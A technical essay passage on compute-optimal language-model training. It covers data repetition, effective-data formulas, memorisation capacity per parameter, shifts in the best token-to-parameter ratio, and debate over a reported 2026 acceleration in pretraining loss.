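At 1,900 tokens per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters would train on 133 trillion tokens. Good text is scarce at that scale, so developers often train on their best sources several times. The model then processes more tokens than the dataset contains, so the ratio depends on whether repeated tokens are counted.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff and colleagues, found that up to four passes through the same text lowered the loss almost as much as an equal amount of new text. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all.

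Huang and colleagues' experiments show how close the match can be. They trained models with 60 to 778 million parameters for one to four passes. The table gives test losses for the largest. (The ratios leave out embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers.)

| Different tokens per parameter | Passes | Tokens processed per parameter | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 1 | 12.5 | 2.205 |
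| 12.5 | 4 | 50 | 2.095 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2.088 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 2.045 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 2.045 |

Training for four passes instead of one on the smallest dataset gave about 94% of the improvement expected from four times as much new text. At 50 tokens per parameter, a second pass was as good as new text to within 0.001. Test loss kept falling through all four passes at every model size, even on the smallest dataset, so repetition on this scale caused no overfitting.

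Both studies describe repetition with a formula for effective data. For U different tokens and R passes,

effective tokens = U × [1 + R\*(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R\*))]

R\* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. After many passes, the effective data levels off at U(1 + R\*). In Huang and colleagues' fit, R\* is larger when there is more text per parameter.

| Different tokens per parameter | Four passes are worth | Unlimited passes are worth |
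|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 3.3 passes of new text | 6.7 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 15.6 |
| 400 | 3.8 | 28 |

The last column extends the formula far beyond the four passes that Huang and colleagues tested. It also assumes that a model never overfits, however many times it is trained on the same text.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fixed the text at 200 million tokens and set no limit on computation. With the usual settings, adding passes over the text and parameters stopped lowering the test loss and then raised it. With a penalty on large weights about 30 times the usual strength, larger models kept doing better, much as a well-chosen penalty removed the double descent peak in linear regression. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. By their estimate, the combined methods could match the standard approach with about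 a fifth of the text.

Developers can also use spare computation to change the model. Huang and colleagues tested latent feedback, which adds the model's final internal state for each token to its input for the next. Training then takes about 1.2 times as much computation per token. When there were 400 different tokens per parameter and enough computation for two ordinary passes over them, the model with latent feedback needed 44% to 48% less computation than an ordinary model of the same size to reach the same loss. With 12.5 tokens per parameter, it needed 8% more. But a developer who can choose the model size could do slightly better by using the extra computation to train a larger ordinary model.

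Huang and colleagues cite an experiment with masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. On 100 million tokens, these models reached their lowest loss after 500 passes through the data, compared with 50 for a standard model, and with enough computation they outperformed it. The number of useful passes therefore depends on the training method as well as the amount of text.

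### How much a parameter can remember

A model can overfit text only if it has the capacity to memorise it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) measured this capacity by training GPT-style models on random sequences. Nothing in a random sequence helps to predict the rest, so a model can lower its loss only by memorising. As the dataset grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

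An 8-billion-parameter model could therefore store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. At a loss of 1.97 nats, each token contains about 2.8 bits that the model can't predict from the earlier text. If memorising a token takes that many bits, a model can memorise only about 1.3 tokens per parameter, far fewer than a heavily trained model is trained on.

| Tokens per parameter | Capacity per token | Share of the unpredictable part it could store |
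|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 bits | All |
| 20 | 0.18 bits | 6% |
| 1,900 | 0.002 bits | 0.07% |

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until the dataset exceeded their capacity. They then memorised less of each passage and relied more on patterns shared between passages. The double descent peak in test loss appeared where the information in the dataset began to exceed the model's capacity, so the ratio of the two, both measured in bits, predicted where the peak would occur.

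This explains overfitting better than a token count does, but it still doesn't set a minimum amount of training data. GPT-3 had about enough capacity to hold its training text, but it generalised because it was trained on most of that text only once. Even a model with 1,900 tokens per parameter can memorise a passage word for word if the passage appears many times in its training data.

The capacity figure also fits the random-label experiment on CIFAR-10. A random label from ten classes contains about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 of them contain about 166,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the reduced Inception network could store 5.9 million bits, about 36 times as many. Morris and colleagues measured language models, not image classifiers, so the comparison is rough.

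### How stable the ratio is

The loss formula can be used to estimate how better data or a better model should change the best ratio of tokens to parameters. If better filtering makes each token worth two of the old ones, replacing D with 2D in the corrected formula and solving again roughly halves the ratio, from 18 to 9. If a new design makes each parameter worth two of the old ones, the ratio nearly doubles. An improvement that doubles the value of both tokens and parameters leaves the ratio almost unchanged.

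Experiments agree with this, at least in direction. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues in which higher-quality text lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) found that every looped design it tested did best with slightly more tokens per parameter than the ordinary design. Looped models run the same layers more than once, so they get more use out of each parameter.

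Patel and Han estimated the contributions of better data and better models by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and scoring them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. If better data acts like extra tokens, it should have lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity for text of mixed quality.

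Tokenizers differ in how much text they put in each token, so the same book can be 100,000 tokens for one model and 125,000 for another. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) varied the amount of text per token and found that the best number of bytes per parameter stayed nearly constant, while the best number of tokens per parameter did not. If 20 tokens per parameter is best at four bytes per token, then about 16 is best at five bytes per token. The paper recommends stating the ratio in bytes.

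Researchers disagree about whether the best ratio changes with scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found three possible ways to count the parameters of Hoffmann and colleagues' models, with results differing by up to 15%, but the choice hardly affected the recommended ratio. By contrast, *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026), which used written descriptions of molecules instead of ordinary text, found that the best ratio fell steadily as compute budgets grew from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations.

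Part of the disagreement comes from the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues added the loss from model size to the loss from limited text. Huang and colleagues raised each term to the power 3.75, added the results, and took the corresponding root, which makes the larger term count for much more. Simple addition had about three times the error on their data. In the formula Huang and colleagues fitted, the best split is about 21 tokens per parameter at 100 million parameters but only 10 at 70 billion. The second figure is a long extrapolation, since they fitted the formula to models with at most 271 million parameters.

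*Skaling* (2026), which proposed this way of combining the terms, tested both formulas on runs far outside the fitted range. The additive formula's error was about six times the new formula's in one test and almost the same in another. Several formulas can fit small runs well but give different predictions for the large run that a developer wants to plan. New small runs with the developer's own text and model design are a better guide than the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) still uses 20 as a reference point, but warns that the best ratio for its own models and data may differ.

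### A faster fall in loss

Scaling formulas of this kind predict diminishing returns from more computation. Under the corrected formula, ten times as much computation removes about a third of the loss above E, and another tenfold increase removes about a third of what remains above E. If methods stay the same and computation grows at a steady rate, the loss should fall more slowly each year.

OpenAI's published results show the opposite. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, reported the loss of OpenAI's models on a held-out sample of the company's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times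 as fast.

These results don't show whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters has changed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that OpenAI's chart gives dates but not training computation. Without that figure, or the numbers of parameters and tokens, nobody outside the company can tell whether the results come from more computation, better text or a better design, each of which would affect the ratio differently.

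gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the change. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, gw argues, and then applied two years of research and a backlog of unused computation within a few months. On that view, some of the steep section is catching up, and its slope is a poor guide to later years.

Measurement may also contribute to the apparent acceleration. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the held-out sample is small and that the results may not correct for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, but a new tokenizer can change the loss per token even if the model predicts the underlying text equally well.

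Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same pretraining loss, and attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to training after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, which falls over time, and notes that pretraining loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the pretraining loss, so it can't show how a developer should divide computation between pretraining and later stages.
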